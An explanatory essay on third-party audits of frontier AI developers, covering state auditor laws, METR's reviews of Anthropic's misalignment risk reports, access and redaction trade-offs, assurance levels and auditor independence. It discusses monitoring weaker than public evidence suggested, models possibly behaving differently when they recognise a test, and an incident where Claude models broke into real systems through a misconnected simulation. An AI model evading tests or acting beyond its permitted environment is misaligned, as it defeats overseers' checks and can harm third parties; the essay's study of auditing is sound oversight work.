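California and Virginia have started with the auditors. According to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. The state's AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a bill, which legislators might consider in early 2027.

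Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors, and California, which is building a licensing system, has no comparable audit requirement. The two could complement each other, because an auditor who inspects a developer's California offices for the Illinois audit may well need to register in California. Registration can exclude people with no qualifications, but it helps audit buyers only if its standards test the right skills.

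### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, already does this kind of work. It has published reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. These reviews are voluntary and are not audits under any law.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models posed. One part concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight claims in support of the rating. In simplified form, most of them belong to three lines of defence:

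- the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly;
- serious misalignment that Anthropic does not know about is unlikely, and the expected harm from the known kind is low;
- monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

METR based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) only on the internal version of that report and described the review as "relatively lightweight". For this review, METR did not have access to the models' weights or Anthropic's staff.

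The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and placed much less weight on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also concluded, from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

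Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change any conclusions. An earlier review led to a more substantial response. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, then followed up with a second review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

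### Agreeing with a conclusion and doubting the evidence

A reader can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only if a model is capable of causing one, the model is misaligned, and the safeguards fail. The probability of a catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

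| | Company's estimate | Auditor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable enough | 2% | 2% |
| It is misaligned | 5% | 30% |
| The safeguards fail | 20% | 60% |
| Overall risk | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Overall risk if the next model is capable enough with 50% probability | 0.5% | 9% |

Both sides might call the present risk low, but they disagree by a factor of 18, which matters a great deal once models' limited capabilities no longer provide protection. Reassurance based on what a model cannot do stops applying when a more capable model arrives, but good safeguards might protect against both models.

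On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the arguments could fail for the same reason. Anthropic supports its claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which alone leads it only to a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training processes used, and an alignment assessment. Suppose that each of four checks would overlook a misaligned model 40% of the time. If the checks are independent, all four would overlook it only 2.6% of the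 time (0.4⁴), but if they share a blind spot, the figure could be as high as 40%. One obvious candidate for a shared blind spot is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Financial auditors who cannot obtain enough evidence can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which means they give no opinion on whether the company's accounts are accurate. An Illinois auditor has to decide whether a developer has "substantially complied", but a yes alone would not show whether it was based on strong evidence or a plausible guess. The auditor can explain this in the section on methods. A better report would give the auditor's own estimate of the risk, a separate verdict on the developer's evidence, and the developments that would make the estimate out of date.

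### From one document to a desk in the office

The October review was based on a document that the audited company wrote, which gave the reviewers far less access than the white-box and outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues want for a rigorous audit. According to Diakopoulos, white-box access makes a clear difference when an auditor is testing whether a language model's guardrails are robust, because the auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model and see whether the guardrails disappear. This test is realistic if thieves might obtain the weights and do the same.

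Emails and interviews might help an auditor find out whether a manager overruled a safety team, but model weights would not. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. The Illinois Act is vague on this point, granting access to "materials" without mentioning interviews. A developer could also argue that a compliance auditor does not reasonably need the weights, since checking whether the company followed its procedures does not require running a model.

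Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and each extra person or computer with access adds a way to steal them. Anthropic adds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce these risks. For example, an auditor can work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement or run tests in a secure enclave that releases only the results.

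Such precautions can make an audit harder to verify. If the developer forbids notes and copies, as the Illinois Act allows, the auditor may be unable to prove later what the documents contained, and a second auditor could not check the first one's work.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team access comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto their publications but can still require redactions.

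For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its pilot study earlier that year, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Redactions to that report removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

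Deeper access can therefore produce a better-informed judgement that outsiders are less able to check. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgements, because other researchers need to see which evidence supported which conclusion. Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable too, especially if the hidden details would speed up the technology that worries the evaluators. A regulator with the right to read the full report could ease this conflict, but the Illinois Act does not give its regulator that right.

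Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems before the auditor reads anything. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, because a mistake had connected the supposed simulation to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

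### Levels of assurance

Auditors' access varies so much that a customer learns very little from the word "audited". Financial auditing distinguishes between reasonable assurance, for which auditors gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair, and limited assurance, for which they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes a similar scale for AI, with four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. A review of a single internal document would rank low on any such scale, well below a review by a team with lasting access to staff, logs and models.

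A scale of this kind would let lawmakers require more assurance for more dangerous models. It would also discourage developers from presenting a two-week review as a year-long investigation. Its weakness is that access is easier to grade than an evaluator's ability to find problems. An evaluator with full access but no valid test for misalignment might earn a high level and still fail to detect it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

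### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, much as a manufacturer does with a notified body for an EU conformity assessment. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the Act does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, so an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

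The Transparency Coalition points to financial auditing as a model because accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they sign. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came to light. But the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and its collapse did not repay Enron's investors. The United States then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and restricted the consulting work they could sell to those companies. No comparable body inspects AI auditors in Illinois.

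It is also unclear what counts as a financial interest, because the Act does not define the term. Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models for a fee, and its main business includes helping companies deploy AI. If it earned large sums by installing an audited developer's models for customers, an unfavourable report could hurt its sales, even if it held no shares in the developer. A court or the attorney general may have to decide whether such a relationship disqualifies an auditor.

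Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better than paying its evaluator directly. With pooled funding, developers could pay into a common fund and a public body could assign the auditors, so no developer could punish an auditor by withholding the next contract. Developers might still lobby the public body, but they would have to do so collectively and more visibly.

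An auditor can depend on a developer for more than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Working at desks inside Anthropic could make these ties more of a problem. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article.

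METR's October review is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism, because its staff published an unflattering judgement that Anthropic could have vetoed. Reviewers without such ties might still have been harsher. Gyges's objection about access is harder to dismiss, because a bank, unlike an AI developer, cannot turn away its government supervisors after a bad report. From 2028 the Illinois Act will require developers to admit an auditor every year, but they will still choose which one. They will also know roughly when the auditor is coming, so they will have time to prepare, as Meta did for the Japanese regulators.
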